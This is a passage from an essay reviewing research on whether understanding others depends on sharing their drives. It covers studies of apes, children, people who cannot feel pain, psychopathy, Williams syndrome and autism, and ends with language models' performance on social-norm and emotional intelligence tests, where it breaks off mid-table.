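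Two further experiments show the same contrast. In the first, young children shared more and stole less when somebody was watching, especially a member of their own group, while an audience made no difference to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees pay close attention to what a rival can see when competing for food, so they probably noticed the audience and didn't care about its opinion. In the second, apes sat closer to a partner after they had watched a video together than after they had watched different ones. Children felt closer still if the partner glanced at them just as the video started, which showed that he knew they were watching too. The glance had no effect on chimpanzees, but the reason is less clear than in the first experiment. They may not have understood what it meant, or they may have understood it and not found the shared experience appealing.

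### How deep the divide is

Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, argue that Tomasello's division between selfish apes and altruistic humans depends on selective use of evidence. They accept that humans cooperate far more than apes do, but see this as a difference of degree.

In one experiment, a chimpanzee could press a button that released juice from a fountain some distance away. Other members of its group could drink the juice, but the chimpanzee at the button couldn't. As the study went on, the chimpanzees pressed more often and for longer. They pressed less when the fountain was outside the enclosure, where the juice was no use to anyone in the group. Among three groups at the same sanctuary, the more tolerant ones gave more. In another experiment, chimpanzees gave up a quarter of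 their food to feed a partner if that partner had earlier been generous or taken a risk for them.

Tomasello grants that chimpanzees and bonobos help both friends and non-friends when they give up little by helping. He proposes that they help to start or keep friendships, and that they act out of good feeling towards those who help them and those they help, without keeping track of favours. This explains the repaid favours fairly well. It is less clear that it explains the helping at the fountain, because the drinkers would presumably have had to notice who was at the button before they could think better of that animal.

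The dispute over why chimpanzees share meat is similar. Tomasello thinks that chimpanzees share a monkey they have caught because others beg and harass them, or to reward allies. Sauciuc and Persson reply that reports from Gombe in Tanzania fit the harassment explanation, but that in captivity gentle begging brings food and harassment usually does not. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, chimpanzee hunters favour those who took part in the hunt, whether or not they were already friends. Tomasello cites an experiment in which chimpanzees shared no more with a partner who had helped to get the food than with one who had done nothing, although children shared more with the helper. Sauciuc and Persson note that researchers choose the pairs in such experiments, while in ordinary life chimpanzees choose whom to work with and beg from.

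Tomasello also disagrees with Sauciuc and Persson about fairness in other primates. In a 2003 study, capuchin monkeys seemed to object when a companion got a better reward for the same task. Tomasello counts six laboratories that failed to reproduce this result with stricter controls, and a single laboratory that failed three times with chimpanzees. Sauciuc and Persson still think there is evidence that chimpanzees sometimes refuse to take part when a partner gets more.

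Researchers also disagree about whether apes feel committed to a shared activity. When an adult suddenly stopped playing, 18-month-old children tried to get her to continue, but three young chimpanzees did not. Later studies found that all the great apes sometimes try to restart an interrupted game or grooming session. Tomasello answers that an animal may do this because it enjoys grooming, without feeling any obligation. He would count it as evidence of commitment if the animal protested when a partner stopped, or if the one leaving made some apology. Sauciuc and Persson object that these signs depend heavily on language, so apes could hardly show them. Tomasello replies that a meaningful look or a pointing gesture can be enough between children, and that chimpanzees could use either but don't.

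The argument about pointing bears more directly on understanding. Sauciuc and Persson report that apes raised among people are better at using a pointing gesture to find food, and that others can learn to after about a dozen trials. Tomasello observes that in nearly all the successful studies the person's hand was within ten centimetres of the food, so the apes may have thought the person was trying to grasp it. They do badly once the hand is 20 centimetres or more away. In one exception, the person had turned to face the right bucket, and Tomasello suggests the ape might have gone there to see his face. When another experimenter pointed without turning, in the same building and with many of the same chimpanzees, the apes failed. Tomasello has the better evidence here, though quick learning would be hard to explain if apes couldn't understand pointing at all.

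Sauciuc and Persson are more persuasive about the children, most of whom came from Western, educated families. In a study of three- and five-year-olds from seven cultures, children in four of the cultures most often kept everything instead of sharing with the experimenter. Even among Western children, some signs of commitment appear in one study and not in another. Tomasello can answer that he predicts generosity mainly after children work together, and these children had just been given something to divide. But if the motives take years to appear and vary this much, researchers can't treat a Western toddler's behaviour as direct evidence of what evolution produced.

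The disputes cast more doubt on the size of the gap in motives than on its existence. Even in the favourable studies, apes help under narrower conditions than people do. None of this evidence shows that apes' weaker wish to help limits their understanding.

### Infants with several carers

Tomasello's account has trouble explaining why shared intentionality appears so early in childhood. If it evolved for foraging, babies have no use for it, yet they share attention and point before they can talk. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera concede that an earlier reply, that such skills take a long time to mature, was inadequate.

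The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy starts her explanation with infants. An ape mother carries her infant constantly and cares for it alone, so it seldom has to win anyone over. Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, argue that by about two million years ago human ancestors relied on fathers, grandmothers and others to help feed and carry the young. A mother's commitment came to depend on how much help she could expect. An infant now had to attract several people who might not want to hold it. One that smiled at the right moment got fed, and so learned to pay attention to faces and voices. Over many generations, the infants best at this were more likely to survive.

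Hrdy and Burkart, too, think that some mindreading came first. In their view, the last ancestors humans shared with chimpanzees could already register what others wanted or intended, and shared care made the young eager to use and develop this ability. Marmosets and tamarins also raise their young with helpers, but they started with much smaller brains and became generous without becoming good mindreaders.

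Hrdy and Burkart describe their reconstruction as speculative, but parts of it have experimental support. In one study, researchers separated marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during their first two months. The twin that reliably heard recorded parental calls in response to its own developed adult-like calls sooner than the twin that heard them less consistently. Chimpanzees that had responsive human carers as well as their mothers also became more eager to help others than wild chimpanzees are. These results suggest that rewarding an infant for engaging with others can bring out abilities that would otherwise stay undeveloped. If so, the infant's drive for attention may work partly by making it practise, and an agent that practised for some other reason might learn much the same thing.

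Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, make the most recent case that shared care came first. Big brains grow slowly, so a mother rearing big-brained young alone would have very few. They estimate that a primate species that raises its young without help can no longer sustain its population once brains exceed about 665 cubic centimetres. Average brain size ranges from 326 to 434 in female great apes and is 1,213 in women. Human mothers avoid the problem by weaning early and having another baby long before the last one can feed itself, which is possible only because others help. Teeth offer some support, with signs of extensive shared care in *Homo erectus*, before brains reached modern size, and of earlier weaning in the still older australopithecines.

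Burkart and colleagues also consider rival starting points, including walking upright and a richer diet. Another is that evolution favoured early birth because it exposed the developing brain to the world sooner. They reason that babies born prematurely today should then benefit. But in a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born early had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after researchers allowed for illness and family background. This is not a very strong test, because a slightly earlier birth to which infants had adapted over many generations could have different effects from a premature one. Their argument that a mother needed help before she could raise more helpless babies seems stronger.

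The 2025 paper makes it more likely that some cooperative motives appeared before very large brains. It provides much less evidence about when mindreading improved, because teeth can show when a child was weaned but not how well it understood other minds. The evidence linking shared care to general generosity still comes from very few independent cases among primates. Burkart and colleagues also admit that it is difficult to tell whether people first came to depend on one another for childcare or for food.

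Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera propose combining the two accounts. The need to win over carers explains why infants share attention so early, but it doesn't explain conventions and institutions, which adults needed in order to coordinate with one another. They suggest that skills useful to infants carried over into adult life, while skills useful to foragers appeared earlier and earlier in childhood. Mothers with help could forage more, and so had more food to share with their helpers.

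### Tameness and teaching

Brian Hare, who led some of the food-competition experiments with chimpanzees, argues that temperament played the main role. In his self-domestication account, set out in *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017), selection against aggression made people more tolerant, which let them cooperate using the social skills that apes mostly use against rivals. Hare thinks much of this change happened late, within the history of *Homo sapiens*, when brains were already large.

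Some of his best evidence comes from foxes at a farm in Siberia, which researchers bred over many generations only for friendliness towards people. In 2005 Hare and colleagues reported that kits from this line followed human gestures to hidden food about as well as puppies did, and better than ordinary farm foxes. Breeding for a friendlier temperament had improved performance on what looks like a test of understanding. But the tame foxes may have done better because they were calm enough to watch the person's hand, in which case fear had been hiding or blocking a skill that foxes already had. Bonobos, Hare's other main example, provide weaker support, since researchers have since questioned whether they are more tolerant than chimpanzees.

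The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives evolved motives a much smaller role. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she compares mindreading to reading print. Humans didn't evolve to read print, but children learn it from people who already can, and Heyes thinks they learn to talk and reason about minds in a similar way. For example, a parent might say that Grandpa is cross because he thought the cake was for him. Over several years of hearing such remarks, the child learns how people's thoughts are connected to their feelings.

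Research on a new sign language in Nicaragua fits this view. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested deaf adults who had learned an early form of the language, which had few signs for mental states. These adults did poorly on a false-belief task, then improved over about the next two years as they learned such signs. Sauciuc and Persson, who do not discuss Heyes's theory, collect other results that bear on it. On false-belief tests that rely on language, children in samples from countries including Japan, Pakistan and Samoa succeeded up to four years later than Western children. Western children tend to learn that people can hold different beliefs before they learn that seeing leads to knowing, but the order is often reversed elsewhere.

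Non-verbal tests give more similar results across cultures, and apes pass some of them too. The simplest interpretation is that humans inherit a basic ability and learn the more explicit form from others. But Heyes doubts that the non-verbal tests measure mindreading at all. Tomasello accepts that recursive mindreading doesn't develop without a social upbringing, so he and Heyes disagree mainly about how much evolution prepared children for it.

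Culture seems to shape the motives as well. Sauciuc and Persson describe a study in which Swedish infants looked longer at an unequal division, as if it surprised them, while infants from the Samburu, a strictly hierarchical Kenyan people, looked longer at an equal one. By about age ten, children are about as willing to share as the adults around them, who made generous choices between 20% and 78% of the time across the cultures studied. A drive for approval could produce all these patterns by making children adopt whatever their community approves of.

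Heyes thinks that human infants inherit powerful general abilities to learn, along with social drives that make them unusually tolerant of other people and interested in them. Without that interest, a child might never pay enough attention to other people to learn about minds. But the interest would then matter mainly because it helps the child learn.

### What remains in dispute

| Account | Order of appearance | Main evidence | Role of cooperative motives in richer mindreading |
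|---|---|---|---|
| Social competition | Mindreading among rivals and allies, long before humans | Records of deception, comparisons of brains and groups | No special role |
| Shared intentionality | Ape mindreading, then motives for foraging together, then recursive mindreading | Experiments on children and apes | Created the need for it |
| Cooperative breeding | Ape mindreading, then shared care and eagerness to engage, then better mindreading | Marmosets, human infants, growth and teeth | Made infants practise it |
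| Self-domestication | Ape mindreading, then tolerance, then cooperative use of it | Tame foxes, bonobos | Freed existing skills for new uses |
| Cultural learning | Tolerance and social interest, then mindreading learned from others | Language, differences between cultures | Kept children attending to their teachers |

In four of the five accounts, some mindreading existed before the distinctively human motives appeared, and the ape experiments support them. Heyes is the exception, because she has long doubted that those experiments show mindreading. The other four accounts agree on fairly simple abilities, such as tracking what a rival has seen or wants.

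Researchers have reached no such agreement about the richer human form, which includes reasoning about what someone thinks of one's own thoughts. Tomasello may be right that it evolved only because people had begun to depend on one another. But the clearest experiments he reviews, on pointing and pupil size, show only that apes and children want different things, not that apes understand less *because* they want less. Sauciuc and Persson mention a more direct comparison from the seven-culture study, in which children who passed a false-belief test were no more generous than those who failed. This counts against a simple link between understanding and giving, but all these children presumably had the usual human social drives.

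Even if we knew the order in which mindreading and cooperative motives evolved, we still wouldn't know whether a different kind of learner needs the motives. If mindreading is mostly knowledge that people can put into words, the motives that first produced it may no longer be necessary. But it may instead be a skill that takes practice and can't be learned from descriptions alone.

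## People in whom understanding others and feeling with them come apart

Some people have never had a feeling that nearly everyone else has. Others have most of the usual feelings but are not much moved by other people's. If understanding people depends on sharing their feelings, both groups should misjudge others in predictable ways. Unlike apes, people in these groups can tell researchers what they think and have had years of practice at living with other people.

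### People who have never felt pain

For *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve people with a rare hereditary disorder of the small nerve fibres that carry pain signals. None of them grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked and pinched them or applied stimuli at 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. If people judge another's pain by simulating it, as simulation theory suggests, these patients should have been bad at judging it.

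The patients took three kinds of test. In one, they rated how much described events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, would hurt someone else. In another, they looked at people's faces and judged whether those people were in pain. In the third, they watched clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar or a woman falling forward on a treadmill, but couldn't see the victims' expressions or hear them cry out. The clips came from a website called Stupidvideos, according to the Neurocritic blog's *Misery and Empathy* (2006).

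The patients rated the pain of the described events much as a comparison group did, and judged pain from faces about as well. But they rated the accidents in the clips as less painful, disagreed more with one another about them, and found them less upsetting to watch. This is close to what the reliability reading predicts. Most people have heard how much it hurts to have a tooth drilled, and a grimace is easy to interpret once someone has learned what it means. Few people discuss how much it hurts to fall on a treadmill, so the patients had to work that out for themselves.

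The patients may have lacked information as well as the feeling of pain. Ordinary viewers know which falls hurt partly because they have fallen over, whereas a patient who had fallen off a skateboard a dozen times would have learned nothing about pain from it. If missing information was the problem, a patient who worked in an accident department might eventually judge the clips as well as anyone. The study also compared the patients' ratings with those of other viewers, who may have misjudged how much the gymnast was hurt.

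Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions gave higher pain ratings for both faces and clips. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently empathic person can make up for never having felt pain. A correlation among twelve people is fragile, but if it holds, the patients compensated for one missing feeling with another human feeling, which is less encouraging for an agent that has neither.

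Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that the insula and mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Other researchers had interpreted this activity as a sign that observers were re-creating the pain in their own pain circuits, but these patients were very unlikely to be doing that. Danziger's team think the two regions respond to how distressing the sight is. Since grief and social exclusion also activate these regions, Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on those experiences to make sense of an injury.

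*Pain suffering and the self* describes similar findings in people born without a limb. When they see someone else's injury to that limb, they seem to understand the pain by inference, though the sight still distresses them.

Paul, a man who has never felt pain, gives a less hopeful account in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*. As a child, he once bent his own fingers until they broke because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner. He says he has trouble showing empathy to people in pain, and that "it is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." The twelve patients' scores suggest he might do better on a test than he expects, at least if he could see the other person's face. But he may mean that he doesn't grasp what the pain is like, which a rating out of ten wouldn't show.

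### Dampening pain with a pill

Researchers can't easily tell whether people who have never felt pain are held back by the missing feeling or by the experience they missed as a result. Placebo experiments help separate the two, because participants have felt pain all their lives and lose some of it only during a laboratory session.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, convinced 49 people that a placebo was a strong painkiller and used another 53 as controls. Each participant received electric shocks and watched another person appear to receive them. The placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful than the controls did, by 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful (by 0.52 standard deviations) and less unpleasant to watch (by 0.44). The researchers had told the placebo group that the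 treatment did nothing for the other person, so they seem to have judged that person's pain by their own dulled sense of pain.

In a second experiment, 50 people received the placebo treatment, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. The naltrexone group rated both their own pain and the other person's higher than the other group did. This suggests that the body's opioids had lowered both ratings.

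Later experiments from the same laboratory in Vienna give less support to the idea that people need their own pain to estimate another's. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, tested 90 people and published their plan in advance. The placebo again reduced participants' own pain, but it had no reliable effect on how painful they thought the other person's shocks were or how unpleasant they found watching them, with differences of between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations.

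Hartmann's team also measured helping. On each trial the other person was due to receive six shocks, and the participant could prevent between one and five of them by squeezing a handgrip hard enough. The placebo group helped less often than the controls when their effort would prevent only one shock. When it would prevent more than one, the two groups helped about equally often, though the placebo group squeezed slightly less hard overall. The placebo group squeezed as hard as the controls to win money for themselves, so the pill hadn't reduced their effort in general.

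Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to exclude the effects of expectation in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another, and described both as aids to brain scanning. To the researchers' surprise, naltrexone made the participants' own shocks hurt slightly less. It also reduced their distress at another person's shocks, but did not reliably change their estimates of how much those shocks hurt. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that in the earlier studies, participants' beliefs about the painkiller had affected their ratings of the other person's pain. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia* describes a similar pattern in another placebo study, where distress fell a little but estimates of the other person's pain did not.

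| Experiment | Participants | Own pain | Estimate of the other's pain | Distress at the other's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rütgen and colleagues, placebo | 102 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Rütgen and colleagues, naltrexone added to placebo | 50 | Higher than with placebo alone | Higher | Higher |
| Hartmann and colleagues, placebo | 90 | Lower | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Braunstein and colleagues, naltrexone alone | 35 | Slightly lower | No reliable change | Slightly lower |

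Estimating another's pain was also easy in these experiments. In the 2026 version, a coloured arrow indicated whether the next shock would be painful, and a photograph then showed the other person looking relaxed or in pain. Someone who felt nothing could have given sensible answers by following the arrow. The task was therefore closer to judging pain from a face, which the patients with no sense of pain did well, than to judging it from the silent clips. A placebo experiment with clips like those would better test the reliability reading.

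The results do fit the motivational reading. Hartmann's participants who found the shocks more unpleasant to watch helped somewhat more, while estimates of the other person's pain were almost unrelated to helping. The first correlation was weak, and the researchers had not planned to look for it. But the pattern is what one would expect if people can know how much something hurts without being moved to help.

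### Knowing right from wrong without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. Researchers usually assess it in prisoners, using a checklist scored from an interview and official records. Studying people with psychopathy can test whether someone can learn what is wrong without the usual concern for victims.

Early evidence suggested that people can't understand others without feeling with them. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair, in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder had trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair's patients tended to condemn both,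 whatever the rules were. But patients who hope for release have a good reason to condemn every act they are asked about, so they may have understood the difference better than their answers suggested.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive for prisoners to look good by condemning every act. They told 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts other people considered morally wrong, and asked them to identify which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

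Maaike Cima and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion in their 2010 paper, "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care." They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. In some dilemmas, a person could save several lives by harming someone with their own hands, and in others by a less direct action such as pulling a switch. All three groups judged the hands-on harm less permissible. However, the study included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

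Other studies disagree about whether people with psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests one reason. It found that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do in a dilemma, but not what they judged acceptable. A meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement.

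The dilemmas may be too easy, because people can answer them from general principles they have learned. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes this objection and reports studies in which members of the public judged causing fear separately from causing physical harm. Participants high in psychopathy found it more acceptable than others did to frighten someone, but differed little from others about physical harm. People with psychopathic traits often seem to feel less fear. Their unusual judgements therefore mostly concerned a feeling they seem to have less of, much as the pain-insensitive patients' errors did.

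But someone who thinks it acceptable to frighten people may still know that others disapprove. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own moral standards from their knowledge of society's. American online workers judged dilemmas either by their own standards or by what society would find acceptable. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy have different personal standards and also a somewhat different idea of society's. Their moral knowledge is probably good enough to refute the strict reading, but it doesn't seem entirely normal.

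### Taking another's perspective when asked

Lindsey Drayton, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues (2018) tested whether prisoners high in psychopathy notice what another person can see. In their task, a cartoon avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls. The participant can see all the dots, but the avatar can't see those behind it. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) explains that people usually take longer to report how many dots they can see if the avatar sees a different number. The avatar's view is irrelevant to the question, so the delay suggests that people automatically work out what the avatar sees.

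The avatar's view slowed prisoners high in psychopathy much less than other prisoners. Those it slowed least tended to have more assault charges. Yet when the researchers asked how many dots the avatar could see, even the psychopathic prisoners answered accurately (Medical Xpress, 2018). Baskin-Sommers concluded that they can consider other people's thoughts but do so only when it serves their own goals.

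The delay may not measure perspective-taking. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, which discusses the same kind of task, notes that the avatar's gaze may just draw people's attention to one side of the room, as an arrow would. If so, the psychopathic prisoners were less distracted by a direction cue, and we would learn little from the delay about their interest in other minds. Counting dots is also very different from judging what somebody feels.

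When prisoners have to judge feelings, the results vary. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021) describes a study of 94 male prisoners, who saw pictures of two people together, one with their face covered, and chose the expression that fit the covered face. Those with higher psychopathy scores did worse with several emotions, including fear and happiness. The men were taking another's perspective deliberately, so a failure to do it automatically can't explain their difficulty. But *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reviews several studies in which people with psychopathy or callous traits had no substantial trouble on such tasks. In two of these studies, the participants gave normal answers, but their brain activity differed from other people's.

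*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) may help to explain this mixture. The researchers scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of bodily injuries. Men high in psychopathy had a typical response in brain regions associated with pain when they imagined that the injury was their own, but an atypical response when they imagined that it was someone else's. So they apparently had the relevant feeling, but thinking about another person did not bring it on in the usual way. They could still use what they knew about their own pain to estimate another's, which makes them a poor model of an agent that has no such feeling.

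Children with callous traits show a similar split. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010), boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less concern for victims of aggression than other boys did. They were not reliably worse at taking another's perspective. Autistic boys in the same study found perspective-taking harder but cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did.

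*Thinking about Others' Minds* distinguishes between being able to consider other minds and being inclined to. This matters for reliability because most tests prompt people to think about someone else, whereas ordinary life often doesn't. Suppose a nurse knows that the music teacher hates being seen from the corridor while he is washed. If she never thinks of this unless asked, she may leave the door open every morning and still pass any test of what she knows about him.

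A failure of this kind might be easier to correct than a failure to understand. The ward could put "close the door" on a checklist, and the nurse would then do it whether or not she cared. But someone would have to think of the door first, and the next problem might be one that nobody had listed, such as a visitor reading the teacher's letters aloud. Concern for the teacher would make the nurse look out for such problems. An agent without that concern would need some other reason to look out for them.

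### Sociable people with weak mindreading

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by a small missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it usually have a learning disability and are often strikingly friendly, even towards strangers. If a strong interest in people were enough for good mindreading, they should be very good at it.

Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000) compared children with Williams syndrome to children with other learning disabilities who had similar language skills and general ability. The children with Williams syndrome were no better at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, or at explaining people's actions in terms of their thoughts. Yet in earlier work, adults with the syndrome had been better than a comparison group at judging mental states from photographs of eyes. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan therefore proposed that mindreading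 has two components. One is the quick perception of feelings and intentions in faces and voices, which Williams syndrome largely spares, and the other is reasoning about what people believe.

The comparison with other learning-disabled children matters because false-belief tasks also require memory and language. It suggests that the children's sociability gave them no advantage in reasoning about beliefs. This is some evidence against a simple version of Hrdy and Burkart's idea that eagerness to engage with people improves mindreading through practice, since these children presumably got plenty of practice. Their learning disability may have kept them from benefiting, though. The study shows that strong social interest isn't sufficient for this kind of mindreading, but not whether some social interest is necessary.

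Brain injuries provide evidence that feeling with others and reasoning about them depend on partly separate systems. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, cites Simone Shamay-Tsoory's work on patients with brain damage. In a 2009 study, she and her colleagues found that patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the frontal lobe, had low affective empathy but could still reason about beliefs. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower down in the middle, had the opposite problem. This second group makes it unlikely that the first group could still reason about beliefs just because that task is easier.

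However, the patients who had lost affective empathy were also worse at recognising emotions, though they could still work out what others believed. People may recognise emotions partly by sharing them, or the injuries may have damaged two neighbouring mechanisms at once. It is hard to choose between these explanations because the groups were small and injuries are seldom confined to one brain region. A machine that predicted beliefs well might likewise be worse at predicting feelings, and false-belief tests would not reveal this.

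### Misreading in both directions

Autism might seem to be the opposite of psychopathy, with concern intact and mindreading impaired. *Dissecting empathy* found a similar pattern in 110 young adults from universities and the wider community. Those with more autistic traits were worse at taking another's perspective but shared others' feelings normally, while those with more psychopathic traits shared feelings less but took perspectives normally. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a later review, adds that people who had difficulty identifying their own emotions also tended to share others' feelings less, and that this link was separate from the one with psychopathic traits.

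The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that such findings describe only half of the problem. Researchers usually attribute misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person, but Milton proposed that two people who experience the world differently will each find the other hard to read. He called this the double empathy problem. For example, an autistic guest at a party may misjudge why her host keeps asking whether she is enjoying herself, while the host may see that she isn't smiling and wrongly conclude that she is bored.

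Some experiments support the less familiar half of this claim, that non-autistic people have trouble understanding autistic people. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people while a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting or did something else to provoke a reaction. Non-autistic viewers then tried to work out what had happened from the reaction, and generally did worse when the person in the film was autistic. In the same year, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles to act out interactions, such as one mocking the other. Non-autistic observers found the autistic people's animations harder to interpret.

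In a 2020 study, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight people. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. Many people took this as evidence that autistic people communicate well with one another and that communication problems arise between the two groups.

Crompton and a larger team repeated the experiment with 311 people and published the results in 2025. This time, chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people passed on about as much as the others. Autistic people again communicated as effectively as non-autistic people, so the study doesn't support the view that autism involves a general failure to communicate. But it also removes some of the best-known evidence that the two groups have special trouble communicating with each other. How well participants said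 they got on still depended partly on who they were talking to.

Passing on a story is a limited test of understanding. A person can repeat that a bear stole somebody's sandwich without knowing how the speaker feels about it, so the 2025 results don't contradict Sheppard's or Edey's. Together, the experiments suggest that people are worse at reading people who express themselves in unfamiliar ways, but can still exchange explicit information with them well. If so, a system that had to infer the music teacher's wishes from his face would be more likely to misread him than one that had his letters.

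The double empathy problem, in which autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, may also come from unfamiliarity rather than different drives. Autistic people feel fear, affection and embarrassment, and a non-autistic person who has lived with an autistic sister for twenty years may read her very well. If so, the problem is a reason to give an AI a lot of evidence about the people it serves, but it doesn't show that the AI must share their drives.

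### How much a single missing part can show

All these people share most drives with the people they are trying to understand. The patients who had never felt pain knew grief, disappointment and fear, and could use them to think about an injury. A prisoner high in psychopathy has presumably wanted things badly and hated losing them. The evidence therefore shows what happens when one human capacity is missing or weak and the others can compensate for it.

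*How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* (Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety, 2009) gives some indication of how that compensation might work. The researchers told 23 ordinary people about patients with a rare disease who felt pain when touched with a cotton swab, but only a light touch when stuck with a needle. The participants then saw pictures of each and imagined what the patients felt. For the painful swab, they used much the same brain regions as when they imagined an ordinary person's pain from a needle. For the painless needle, they also used regions involved in distinguishing oneself from others and in holding back a reaction.

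The participants had never met anyone like these patients, but they could imagine familiar pain with a new cause, while suppressing their own response to needles. An agent that can't feel pain would have no such response to suppress, which could make it *less* prone to assume that everybody is like itself. But it also couldn't draw on its own experience of pain to imagine what the swab felt like. It would have to predict the patient's behaviour from what it knew about pain in other people, adjusted for the disease.

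We can't reliably estimate how an agent with no human drives would do by adding up the impairments seen in these groups. Losing one feeling may do little harm because the others compensate, so losing all of them could do far more harm than the separate cases suggest. The harm could also be smaller than this reasoning suggests, because a machine can learn from the recorded experience of millions of people, whereas the twelve patients who underrated the accidents had learned about pain from the people they met.

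Upbringing is as hard to separate out as biology. From infancy, these people had parents who comforted them and told them when they had hurt someone. The pain-insensitive patients presumably learned what a drilled tooth is like for others by hearing people talk about it, but they already knew what it was to dread something. Their success therefore can't show how much a learner that had never dreaded anything could get from such talk.

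## What language models show

The patients who had never felt pain could draw on grief and fear when they judged someone else's injury. A language model has no body to injure and no innate drives such as hunger or fear, so it is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether an agent needs human drives to understand human values. The test is imperfect because people with those drives wrote the training text, and the model may have acquired drives that work like theirs along with the facts.

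### Predicting what people find acceptable

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested whether models can predict how acceptable people find everyday behaviour, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

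Participants could give only whole numbers, so the fairest comparison rounds the models' estimates too. After rounding, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than 553 of the 555 participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of them, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

These percentages probably overstate the models' advantage, because the models were estimating the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. A man who thinks nobody should be ashamed of crying might give crying on a bus a 9, even though he knows most people wouldn't. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That seems right for spitting in church, but less so for behaviour that people argue about. A better comparison would ask people to predict the average too, which the researchers suggest for future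 work. Still, the models' unrounded estimates were off by less than one point on average, which would be hard to achieve without knowing a great deal about American manners.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores, because errors caused by missing drives should cluster where those drives matter. The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more appropriate than people did, perhaps because films and novels focus more on the couple than on the people sitting behind them. All four also rated mumbling at the cinema as less appropriate than people did, although it is the politest way to talk there. Three rated reading in church as less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people pictured hymn books. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class about 2, while people rated it nearly 8.

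Strimling and colleagues suspect that some of this knowledge comes only from experience. But only the error about kissing looks much like the result of a missing drive, since a person who had sat behind a kissing couple at the cinema would remember the discomfort. The other errors look more like misreadings of a very short description. Other models rated reading in church too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high, so the low ratings can't be an unavoidable result of having no body.

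### Recognising emotions and dealing with them

Models have also done well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and ran each test ten times per model. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose what Alfonso most likely feels from a list that includes hope, regret and relief.

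| What the test asks for | Models' average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| The best way for someone to handle a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
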